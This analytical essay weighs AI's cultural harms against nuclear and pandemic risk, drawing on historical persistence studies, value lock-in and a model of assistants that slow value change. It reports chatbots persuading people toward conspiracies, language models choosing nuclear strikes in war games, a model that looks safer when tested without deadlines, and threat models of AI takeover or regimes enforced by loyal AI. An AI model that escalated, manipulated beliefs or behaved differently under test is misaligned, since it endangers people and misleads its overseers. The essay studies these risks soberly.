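A harm can reach a global scale by affecting everyone slightly. The World Health Organization's estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 gives an idea of how slightly. Suppose that each death cost 16 years of life:

14.9 million × 16 years = about 238 million years of life

That loss is about 0.03 years, or 11 days, for each of eight billion people. A cultural change that made everyone's life 0.1% worse for 30 years would cause the same total loss, if years of life can be traded against quality of life in this way. No experiment on AI and culture so far could have detected so small an effect, so they cannot rule out that AI is already doing this much harm. By the same calculation, a 0.1% improvement would be an equally large benefit, and cheap tutoring or medical advice could easily provide one.

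People who want misaligned culture to be a high priority need better evidence than this possibility. A long experiment in places where AI is just arriving would be much more useful than more tests of which country a model resembles, which would add little because they concern only the first step of the argument. For example, an education ministry that could not give every school an AI tutor at once could choose at random which schools received it first. Researchers could then compare pupils' values, friendships, use of local languages and satisfaction with life after one year and after three. It would be important to choose whole schools rather than individual pupils, because norms depend on what other people do.

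Such a trial would still miss very small effects. With 10,000 people in each group, it could usually detect a difference in life satisfaction of about 0.04 standard deviations. It would need more people to do this if it assigned whole schools rather than individuals. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, that difference is 0.08 points, or 0.8% of the scale, which is eight times the loss in the example. But a trial could detect or rule out the larger losses that would make misaligned culture an urgent problem.

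Researchers could also put Bursztyn's question to people who use AI companions and writing assistants, asking how much they would need to be paid to give one up alone, and how much they would pay to have everyone around them give it up too. If many users wanted to be paid in the first case but would pay in the second, that would be direct evidence that AI had spread a practice that many of its users would rather live without.

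## Whether a harmful cultural change would last

By the break-even formula adapted from MacAskill's model, a cultural harm can rival a risk of extinction only if it lasts far longer than the few years that a trial of AI tutors could follow pupils. Older cultural changes are therefore the best available guide to how long such harms last. Some seem to have shaped attitudes for centuries after their causes disappeared, but others vanished within a generation.

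### Attitudes that outlasted their causes

The slave trades took people from Africa for more than 400 years, and by the end victims were often betrayed by people they knew. A German missionary interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone in the 1840s and found that relatives or friends had sold almost 20% of them. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) asked whether these conditions made mistrust a sensible habit, and whether parents then passed it on to their children.

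The study combined a 2005 survey of 17 African countries with estimates of how many people slave traders had shipped from each ethnic group. About 20,000 respondents from 185 groups had rated their trust in relatives, neighbours and others from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). The study compared people within the same country and allowed for differences in age, education, occupation and religion. Where a group's losses were one standard deviation higher, its members' trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. For trust in neighbours, that is about 0.15 points on the scale. The slave trade explained only about 1% of the variation in trust in neighbours.

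Groups near the coast lost more people, and in Africa trust rises with distance from the coast. In Asia and Europe, which these trades did not raid, the study found no such pattern. Losses among a person's ancestors also affected trust at least twice as much as losses in the place where the person now lives. This suggests that families carried mistrust with them, although bad local institutions also played a part.

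Nunn and Wantchekon could not tell whether the mistrust is fading. It may sustain itself, because people who expect to be cheated may accept weak courts and police, which then make cheating easier. Or the effects of a shock that lasted four centuries may need more than one century to wear off. They cite a study of Germany that points to gradual fading. After 45 years of division, East Germans favoured government intervention more than West Germans did, and the study estimated the gap would take 20 to 40 years to close.

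Voigtlaender and Voth (2011), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, studied persistence over a much longer period. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Of 299 towns with a confirmed Jewish community and a clear record, 218 attacked their Jewish residents. Almost 600 years later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in towns with a medieval pogrom as in others, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. Both the attacks and Nazi voting were fairly rare. Only 37 communities saw major attacks before 1933, and the Nazis won 2.6% of the national vote in 1928.

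Jews had largely disappeared from Germany between the 15th and 17th centuries, so hatred of them must have survived with little contact. Church carvings, religious plays and printed images may have helped preserve it. But Voigtlaender and Voth found no persistence in the trading towns of the Hanseatic League or in towns that grew quickly, and the journal version of *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) describes the exceptions as cities with high levels of trade or immigration.

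Both studies compare places or groups with one another, so they do not show that attitudes across a whole society stayed the same. Anti-Jewish parties had almost no support in Germany by 1914, and antisemitism then rose across the country after the First World War. A difference between two towns can persist while antisemitism rises and falls nationally. The German study therefore suggests that a harmful attitude can survive in weak form and return in a crisis, but it does not show that the attitude did the same damage throughout.

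### The statistical criticism

Places near each other tend to be alike, which makes it easy to find false links between past and present. If medieval violence and modern voting both vary gradually from north to south for unrelated reasons, a comparison of a thousand towns will show a strong correlation, even though the towns provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. In *Understanding Persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly applied three basic checks for such trends to 25 leading studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results lost statistical significance.

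Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated the problem using 250 imaginary towns. They gave each town a "historical" number and an unrelated "modern" number, but made both numbers similar in neighbouring towns. A common statistical test should find a link in about 5% of such cases, but it found one in 38%.

Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 published studies, including the one on African mistrust and the one on German pogroms. Both of those results remained significant after simple controls for geographical trends, but about a third of the 30 did not. When they used more flexible controls and corrected for the similarity of neighbouring places, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level.

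The original researchers tried to account for this problem. Nunn and Wantchekon allowed for links between places up to five degrees apart on the map, which barely changed their results. Lehner (2026) points out in *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* that there is still no accepted rule for choosing this distance, and that a distance that is too short or too long can make a result look more certain than it is. Voigtlaender and Voth also compared towns only a few kilometres apart, which gives some protection against regional trends.

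A study that fails the stricter test may still be right. Conley and Kelly say that history's legacies could be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data cannot show which. Attitudes could still plausibly last for centuries, but the evidence is much weaker than the original statistics suggested.

### Norms that changed within a generation

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for hundreds of years. In Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to zero in 1919, according to figures that the political scientist Gerry Mackie discussed in 1996. He argues that most parents kept binding because they feared nobody would marry a daughter with natural feet, so no family could safely stop alone. Reformers therefore asked families to promise not to bind their daughters' feet and to let their sons marry women with natural feet.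 Once enough families had joined, the reason for binding disappeared.

The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were in a similar position. Such a practice can look permanent and then end within a few years once people discover that others want to stop too, so its age is a poor predictor of how long it will continue.

Attitudes can also change quickly without an organised pledge. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. Many people changed their minds, so the rise did not depend on older generations dying. In both this case and the Chinese one, people could organise, argue in public and see others living differently. A harmful cultural change would have to remove these freedoms to last.

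### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values has become very hard to change. Ordinary technology can have a mild version of this effect. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, give the example of Interstate 20 in Atlanta, which the city's mayor described as "the boundary between the white and Negro communities". A road like this can keep dividing a city after the law has stopped requiring segregation, but it can't act to stop people from building a bridge over it.

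Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could preserve values far more reliably than in the past. They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't claim that anyone will do so. Their argument concerns three ways in which values have usually eroded.

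The first is imperfect copying. Children never absorb exactly what their parents believe, but a computer can keep several copies of a file and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of an error at a given place before the next check, and errors are independent. The chance of losing the correct version is then 1 in 100 with one copy, about 1 in 3,400 with three, and about 1 in 100,000 with five.

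Values also change because new people have to interpret them. The founders of a state die, and later judges decide what their words mean in situations the founders never imagined. Operators could store the original version of an AI system that understood the founders' aims, ask it about new cases, and use it to check whether its successors had drifted from those aims.

Rulers have always depended on people who might disobey. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak documents or ignore orders. A regime whose army, police and civil service consisted of loyal AI systems would be much harder to overthrow from within. Finnveden and his co-authors think such a regime could last if most of the world's economic and military power supported it.

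MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses this argument against the belief that only extinction has lasting effects. He adds that values could also be locked in without a single world government if people lived far longer and kept their power, chose the values of the beings who succeed them, or settled distant star systems that are easier to defend than to attack.

### Competition, error and deliberation

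Competition could undo lock-in if societies with fixed values fell behind more flexible rivals. A regime might avoid this by keeping its aims and changing its methods, for example by adopting every useful invention while still persecuting the same minority. This works best for values that barely weaken a society's ability to compete. A state devoted to growth and conquest might thrive on competition, but one that banned electricity for religious reasons would have to control or isolate every rival.

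Perfect copying does not rule out error either. A rule such as "protect the family" might become useless or harmful if digital minds had no parents, even if computers stored its words accurately. Founders would also have to give an AI system the values they intended, which developers cannot yet do reliably. This is only partly reassuring, because if they gave it the wrong values by mistake, perfect copying could preserve those too.

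Third, people might reconsider the change. Powerful people can change their minds, and many would prefer to leave important moral questions open. Others try to bind their successors. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would remove its guarantee of human dignity, because its drafters had seen what happened under Nazi rule without such a guarantee. Entrenchment can therefore protect people as well as harm them. Deliberation would prevent harmful lock-in only if it happened before someone gained enough power to stop it.

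These replies make permanent lock-in seem unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not show that it is impossible. The claim about storage is the strongest part of the argument. The political step is the hardest to defend, because either one group must gain lasting control over everyone who disagrees, or many groups must entrench similar values at the same time.

### A model of assistants that remember old values

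Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a form of lock-in that nobody intends. They work at Google DeepMind, and their model describes a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns the user's values. As conditions change, the values that would serve people best change too. People learn from experience and from their neighbours, while the assistant pulls them towards the values it has learned from their past. Without neighbours and random variation, the main rules are:

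change in a person's values = *w* × (best values now − person's values) + α × (assistant's picture − person's values)

change in the assistant's picture = λ × (person's values − assistant's picture)

Here *w* is how fast people learn from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls them back, and λ is how fast it updates its model of them. If the best values change steadily, people's values change at the same speed but lag behind by an amount proportional to 1 + α/λ. The lag is therefore largest when the assistant pulls strongly and updates slowly.

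Laws, schools and other institutions can add to the delay. They change partly in response to outside pressure, such as new technology, and partly to match public opinion. If AI assistants keep people attached to older views, institutions change more slowly, which gives people less reason to change their views. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

The table uses their equations and default learning rates, *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1. An added assumption is that institutions move towards public opinion at a rate of 0.05.

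| Assistant's pull (α) | Distance behind steady change, compared with no AI | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change | Speed of institutional change, as a share of outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 25 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 80 | 1/7 |

In one simulation with α at 0.5, people stayed far from the best values after a sudden change, and kept using their assistants because the assistants agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues describe these people as trapped. But the simulation stopped 120 steps after the change, when, by the equations above, more than a third of the gap would have remained and would still have been closing. As long as the assistant keeps learning, the equations imply a delay that may be long but not a permanent lock-in.

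If the assistant instead stops learning (λ = 0) and α is 0.1, people would close only a third of the gap, no matter how long they waited. An extension of the model, in which a developer gives every assistant the same fixed principles, also produces a lasting pull towards one standard. Rules that a company never revises could therefore have more lasting effects than an assistant that slowly adapts to its user.

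The model also shows how people can converge on a poor consensus. Suppose that one group's circumstances call for a value of +1 and another's for −1. Each group finds the value that suits it if people learn mainly from their own circumstances. But if they mainly copy their neighbours, and the two groups mix, everyone ends up near 0, which suits nobody. AI does not cause this convergence, which would also occur in a society that had only telephones and television. In a stable environment, each assistant's picture of its user's values eventually becomes accurate, so the assistant no longer shifts them.

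The model makes the strong assumptions that everyone has an assistant, all the assistants behave alike, and nobody is born or dies. Young people without long histories for an assistant to learn from might adapt faster, which would shorten the delay. The model is also not fitted to data, and its steps do not correspond to months or years.

Its most important assumption for judging harm is that society always changes for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if a country were becoming crueller, an assistant that held people to their earlier values would protect them. They propose an assistant that weakens its influence when its user falls behind, but this has the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide which people were behind the times and which were rightly resisting a bad change.

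### Recovery from plague and nuclear war

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama found that the cities it struck took about two centuries, on average, to regain their earlier size. If Voigtlaender and Voth's German study is right, the local pattern of antisemitism that the plague exposed lasted more than twice as long as the loss of population. They treat the pogroms as a sign of attitudes that already existed, not as evidence that the plague created them.

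Societies recovered much faster from the influenza of 1918, and within a decade the world had more people than before the pandemic. Some survivors suffered for longer. The economist Douglas Almond found in 2006 that Americans who had been in the womb during the pandemic later had less schooling and lower incomes, though other researchers have since argued that part of this difference came from the parents' circumstances. Either way, the pandemic did not permanently change what humanity could achieve.

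Nobody knows how well civilisation would recover from a large nuclear war. Hiroshima regained its earlier population in about ten years, but the rest of Japan could help it rebuild. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that recovery would be likely even after far greater losses. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, with libraries, tools and crops that the first farmers did not have. He worries more about fuel, because a second industrial revolution might need easily reached coal, and people have already burned much of it.

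A society that recovered its technology might not recover its values. MacAskill argues in the same book that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If he is right, survivors could rebuild factories and power stations without restoring equal rights, especially if decades of hunger had favoured armed rulers. They might also develop better values than the societies that fought the war. There is no precedent for such a recovery, so neither outcome can be predicted with confidence.

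The possibility of recovery lowers the long-term stakes of nuclear war and pandemics as well as those of cultural change. On MacAskill's long view, a war that killed billions but allowed full recovery within 500 years would take away little of humanity's future, as would a cultural harm that lasted 500 years. A long-term ranking should therefore compare a permanent cultural harm with extinction or permanent collapse, and a temporary one with a disaster from which survivors could recover.

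### When a cultural change is irreversible

People often call a change irreversible when undoing it would only be slow or expensive. A comparison with extinction needs a stricter meaning, under which people who wanted to undo the change could never do so. A harmful culture would have to meet four conditions:

1. Something keeps the harm going after the people who began it have died.
2. No independent group that lives differently can survive and attract others.
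3. People cannot notice the harm, discuss it openly and change the rules.
4. The arrangement can survive wars, disasters and its own mistakes.

Footbinding met the first condition for centuries but failed the third once reformers could organise. Today's AI systems could help meet the first condition, because companies can copy a model exactly. But companies keep replacing their models, many societies still live by different norms, and legislatures can still regulate AI. A world government with loyal AI police would come much closer to meeting all four conditions than an addictive companion app would.

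The misaligned culture that Kulveit and colleagues fear could last even if its songs, slogans and beliefs changed every week. It would be irreversible if people permanently lost the power to influence it, so the sign to watch is whether voters, parents and customers can still refuse what AI offers them, and whether their refusal has any effect.

The loss of a culture can be permanent even if nothing enforces it. If the last speaker of a language dies and nobody has recorded it, later generations cannot bring it back, even if they are free to try. Cultural bias in models could therefore do irreversible damage without any lock-in, for example if parents stopped using a small language because their children's AI tutors spoke it badly. That community's loss would be permanent, but the rest of humanity could still change course.

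## Whether cultural change makes nuclear war and pandemics more likely

A harmful cultural change that people reverse within twenty years can still have permanent effects if it helps cause a nuclear war in the meantime. The break-even formula omits these effects because it includes only the harm that a culture does directly. A cultural change could be a risk factor for catastrophe, much as high blood pressure is a risk factor in medicine because it makes strokes and heart attacks more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of risk factors to catastrophes in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. His main example is a war between great powers, which would be terrible in itself and could also lead states to build and use even worse weapons.

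### Counting the harm of a risk factor

The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance by 2045. Suppose that a cultural change raises this by a tenth:

New probability: 5% × 1.1 = 5.5%

Harm of the cultural change: 5.5% − 5% = 0.5 percentage points

The illustrative calculation gave 52 million expected deaths from nuclear war. Raising the risk by a tenth would add 5.2 million, provided that small and large wars become more likely in the same proportion. Applied to the superforecasters' 1%, the same increase is 0.1 percentage points, or about 1 million expected deaths. A risk factor can also make a catastrophe worse when it happens. If the same change also made each war a tenth deadlier, the 52 million would rise by 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21), or about 11 million deaths.

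Anyone adding up the risks has to avoid counting these deaths under both nuclear war and culture. The experts' 5% estimate accounts for any cultural changes they expected, so only a change they did not foresee would raise it.

The figure of one tenth is invented. To replace it with a real estimate, researchers would have to show that AI changes some belief or habit, and that this belief or habit affects how likely or how deadly a catastrophe is. For pandemics, there is some evidence on both points.

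### Trust and COVID-19

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) asked why some countries had far more infections than others. They estimated infections in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using deaths, hospital records and reported cases. They then adjusted the figures for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as the seasons, altitude, population density and national income. They compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society.

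Neither of the two main indices of pandemic preparedness had a meaningful association with infections, but trust did, and trust in other people mattered more than trust in government. The model implies that there would have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%) if every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark. With at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, measured by the share of people who say that most others can be trusted, there would have been 40.3% fewer (24.3% to 51.4%).

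These reductions would be real only if trust itself caused the difference, and there are several reasons to doubt that it did. Countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and because Bollyky and colleagues tested each social measure separately, some of the 40.3% may be due to those instead. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so a good or bad response to the virus could have affected the answers in some countries. The analysis also left 60.6% of the variation in infections unexplained.

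It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. Richer countries with more trust vaccinated more of their people, but the association between trust and infections already existed in the first ten months, before vaccines were available. People who trust their neighbours may be more willing to stay at home when ill or wear a mask if they expect others to do the same. That is plausible, but comparing national averages can't confirm it.

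Even a small part of the modelled effect would mean many more deaths. Suppose AI reduced trust enough to raise infections by 4%, about a tenth of the figure for trust in other people, and deaths rose in proportion. A pandemic like COVID-19, which caused 14.9 million excess deaths in two years, would then cause about 600,000 more. No study has shown that AI has reduced trust by this much, or at all, across a whole country.

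### Chatbots, vaccines and conspiracy theories

Experiments on individuals have had mixed results. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Neil Sehgal and colleagues, 2025) studied 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some parents talked to a chatbot for three minutes, some read official health material, and some did neither.

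Parents who used a chatbot became more willing to vaccinate than parents who received no message, by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. But the chatbots did no better than the official material, and their effect had faded after 15 days, while the effect of the official material was still there after 45 days. The researchers measured what parents said they intended to do, so the results may overstate how many children would get the vaccine.

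Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the ordinary version had similar effects. A chatbot durably weakened such beliefs in Costello's earlier experiment, but the researchers had asked it to argue against them, so that result doesn't show that AI generally leads people towards the truth.

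The remedies were fairly simple. A second conversation correcting the first reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Warning people beforehand that an AI may try to influence them could also help, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests for political topics.

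AI's effect on the next pandemic could therefore depend heavily on how a few companies and governments instruct their models. An ordinary assistant that gave accurate advice might slightly raise vaccination rates in places where doctors are scarce. A popular assistant whose owner distrusted vaccines could do a lot of harm in the few months when an outbreak is still small enough to stop, and a correction a year later would come too late for many people.

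### The norm against using nuclear weapons

The most important cultural influence on the risk of nuclear war may be the widespread belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this belief the nuclear taboo and argues that both it and the fear of retaliation have restrained leaders. Fear of retaliation alone doesn't easily explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, against an enemy that had none, though the danger of drawing in China or the Soviet Union was also a reason for caution.

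The norm against using nuclear weapons developed after the weapons themselves. In 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets just as one would use a bullet. Few leaders of a democracy would say this now. The norm grew within a few decades and could weaken as quickly, particularly as the last survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki die.

The taboo against using nuclear weapons may already be weaker than it looks. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority said they would approve of the attack, even if it killed 2 million civilians. Answers about an imaginary war are a poor guide to what people would accept in a real one, and presidents don't base such decisions on opinion polls. But the survey suggests that public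 revulsion would not necessarily stop a leader who wanted to strike.

There is no direct evidence that AI is changing this norm among voters or leaders, but researchers have tested whether AI models follow it. The results would matter if officials came to rely on such models for advice in a crisis, because a cultural bias in the models could affect a decision about war.

### Language models in simulated crises

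In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models faced crises such as a threat to an ally or fear of a first strike. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

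At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland or went further. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two the simulation's random accidents turned a smaller nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

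GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but did so in every game where time was running out. A test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

But the rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating was partly just good play. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

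Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's restraint. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a board game about control of a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so it could launch them to destroy its rival, Beta, and win without risking retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. In the "desperate" scenario Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, in the "balanced" one the two sides were level, and in the "dominant" one Alpha would win without launching.

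Each model played every scenario 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. For four of the nine, the launch rate was lower in Japanese than in English by a statistically significant margin in at least one scenario:

| Model | Desperate: English / Japanese | Balanced: English / Japanese | Dominant: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
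| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |

The other five, including GPT-5.2, showed no significant drop in Japanese and launched in at least two-thirds of the runs in every scenario and language.

A further test on Claude Sonnet suggests that the language of its reasoning matters more than the language of the question. Given the same English prompt in the dominant scenario, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral duty or the loss of millions of lives.

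Touchent suggests that models absorb Japan's memory of the atomic bombings from its language, which has many everyday words for things and people that the bombs affected. If so, a cultural bias can make a model safer. But the explanation is uncertain, because the word "Hiroshima" appeared in Japanese only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches in the dominant scenario to zero, although France has never suffered an atomic bombing. Other languages are not safer in general, since French and Portuguese raised Gemini Pro's launches in that scenario from 53% to 100%.

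The results are also fragile. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, a larger change than switching from English to Japanese caused without that instruction. Claude Opus produced the translations, so small differences in wording could explain part of the effect in the Claude models, but they would not easily explain the effect in Gemini.

Both studies are weak evidence about what states would do. A model in a game has no family in the target area and will not have to live with the result, whereas a president has seen pictures of Hiroshima and has advisers, allies and officers who may object. Payne also cites a 2024 study in which models were more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, which is another reason not to treat models as stand-ins for people.

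The studies are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. If an official asked a model for options an hour before a deadline, the answer might depend on the language of the request or a detail of the instructions, and the official probably wouldn't know. This would be a serious fault even if the model's average advice were sensible. But it could raise the risk of nuclear war only if people acted on the advice, and armed forces can avoid most of the danger by keeping such models out of these decisions.

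### How survivable harms could combine

A broader argument holds that AI could cause many separate harms, each of which society could survive alone, and that together they could end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this accumulative risk, in contrast to the decisive risk of a sudden AI takeover. Her argument has five steps:

1. Different AI systems cause limited damage in different places.
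2. The damage spreads through connected economic, political and military systems.
3. The separate problems make one another worse.
4. Society becomes less able to repair itself.
5. A further shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover.

In her example, by 2040 fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people distrust governments that watch them constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, rumours turn neighbours against each other, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The earlier cultural damage is much of the reason people can't deal with the blackout, though it didn't cause it.

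The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity losing its future, and replies that the world is now far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. Those connections could spread a collapse everywhere, but they don't explain why survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from COVID-19 within a few years. Connections can also help recovery, since countries with electricity could send food and engineers to those without.

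The number of steps is another reason for caution. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3%. That would still be worth a great deal of effort to prevent.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), by a philosopher at Oxford, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact so that their combined effect is much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the combined effect will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales tries to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he sets aside most of AI's benefits.

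His second claim is the most useful here because it explains how one harm can make society worse at dealing with others. Inequality and unemployment may cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies may exhaust hospitals, officials and the public. Rich people who can buy protection may see little reason to act. If disinformation leaves people without shared facts, they may be unable to agree on what the problem is. This last possibility is the closest to misaligned culture, and it fits the findings on trust and COVID-19, though those findings are uncertain.

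Bales describes three ways this could end in an existential catastrophe: a few people or states gain lasting control, AI systems gradually take over most decisions, or a weakened society fails to stop an AI takeover. He calls this part of the argument speculative, and it is much weaker than the rest because most societies that handle a crisis badly don't lose their future permanently.

But a risk factor does not need the final step. Bales briefly mentions that a society less able to respond could be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. If distrust delayed the response to an epidemic by a month, many more people could die, even if society recovered completely. The case for cultural change as a risk factor is therefore stronger than the case for it as an existential catastrophe, although the predicted harm is smaller.

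### Cultural changes that make catastrophe less likely

The same reasoning applies to beneficial changes. If a cultural change reduced the 5% risk of nuclear catastrophe by a tenth, its contribution would be a reduction of half a percentage point. Bales notes that AI itself could help in two ways. A dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI carefully, and AI might make public institutions more capable.

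Shared norms have helped rival states cooperate before. During the Cold War, doctors on both sides agreed that smallpox threatened everyone, whatever their governments thought of each other. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against the disease in 1958, and both superpowers supplied vaccine. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century, and its last natural case was in 1977. If AI translation and advice made it easier for scientists in hostile countries to work together, they could reduce the danger from the next pandemic.

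Norms still need enforcement, however, because a country can accept a norm while secretly breaking it. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history in secret, including work on smallpox.

A single cultural change could also reduce one risk and increase the other. People who trust their government more may follow health advice sooner, but they may also be readier to support a leader who threatens a nuclear strike. Counting AI's effect on trust as a risk factor would require estimating both effects, and it is currently uncertain whether together they would raise or lower the total risk.

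## What makes a harm a priority

Whether a government or charity should spend money on reducing a harm depends on how much good the extra money would do. People usually estimate this by combining the harm's scale, neglectedness and tractability. Knowing exactly how much a cultural change added to the risk of nuclear war would therefore not be enough to decide whether to spend money on addressing it.

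### Good done per extra dollar

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on their careers, defines each criterion as a ratio in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

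Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose one disease destroys 1 million years of healthy life a year and receives $100 million, while another destroys 10 million years and receives $10 billion. Suppose also that doubling the spending on either would solve a tenth of the problem. An extra $1 million raises spending on the smaller disease by 1%, which solves about 0.1% of the problem and saves 1,000 years. The same amount raises spending on the larger disease by only 0.01% and saves 100 years. An extra dollar therefore does a tenth as much good against the larger disease, even though that disease is ten times as bad.

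Problems differ so much that 80,000 Hours has scored them on logarithmic scales, where two points stand for a factor of ten. Ending the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics scores 16 for scale, the same as cutting the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. The 2022 forecasts suggest a lower score. The experts' median estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to about 1.6%, or roughly 14 points, and the superforecasters' add up to less than 0.1%, or roughly 12. The score of 16 might allow for a collapse short of extinction, and 80,000 Hours warns that its yardsticks are not fully up to date. Still, even for the two dangers with the best data, the scores range from 12 to 16, a factor of 100.

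A problem's score also depends on how broadly someone defines it. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of that field. Similarly, an advocate could make cultural bias look urgent by picking one language that a small grant would help, while a sceptic could make misaligned culture look hopeless by including every harmful custom in the world.

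The neglectedness of cultural misalignment is also hard to judge, because many people already work on culture indirectly. In 2017, 80,000 Hours decided to count only resources that people intend for a problem, and to account for other efforts when judging tractability. By that rule, misaligned culture is very neglected, because few people study how AI affects it, but it is also less tractable, because doubling their number would add little to the total effort.

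### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to estimate scale when an event has long-lasting effects. Significance is the average value, good or bad, of some feature of the world per year of the extra time it exists because of the event. Persistence is how long the feature lasts in total. Contingency is the share of that time which would not have happened without the event. If *V* is the feature's total value, *T* is how long it lasts, and Δ stands for the change that the event makes:

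significance × persistence × contingency = (Δ*V* ÷ Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T* ÷ *T*) = Δ*V*

Suppose AI companions spread a habit that does as much harm each year as the loss of a million years of healthy life. The habit lasts for 100 years, but television and phones would have kept it going for 40 of those years anyway, so AI is responsible for the other 60. Contingency is therefore 0.6, and the harm due to AI is equivalent to losing 60 million years of healthy life, not 100 million.

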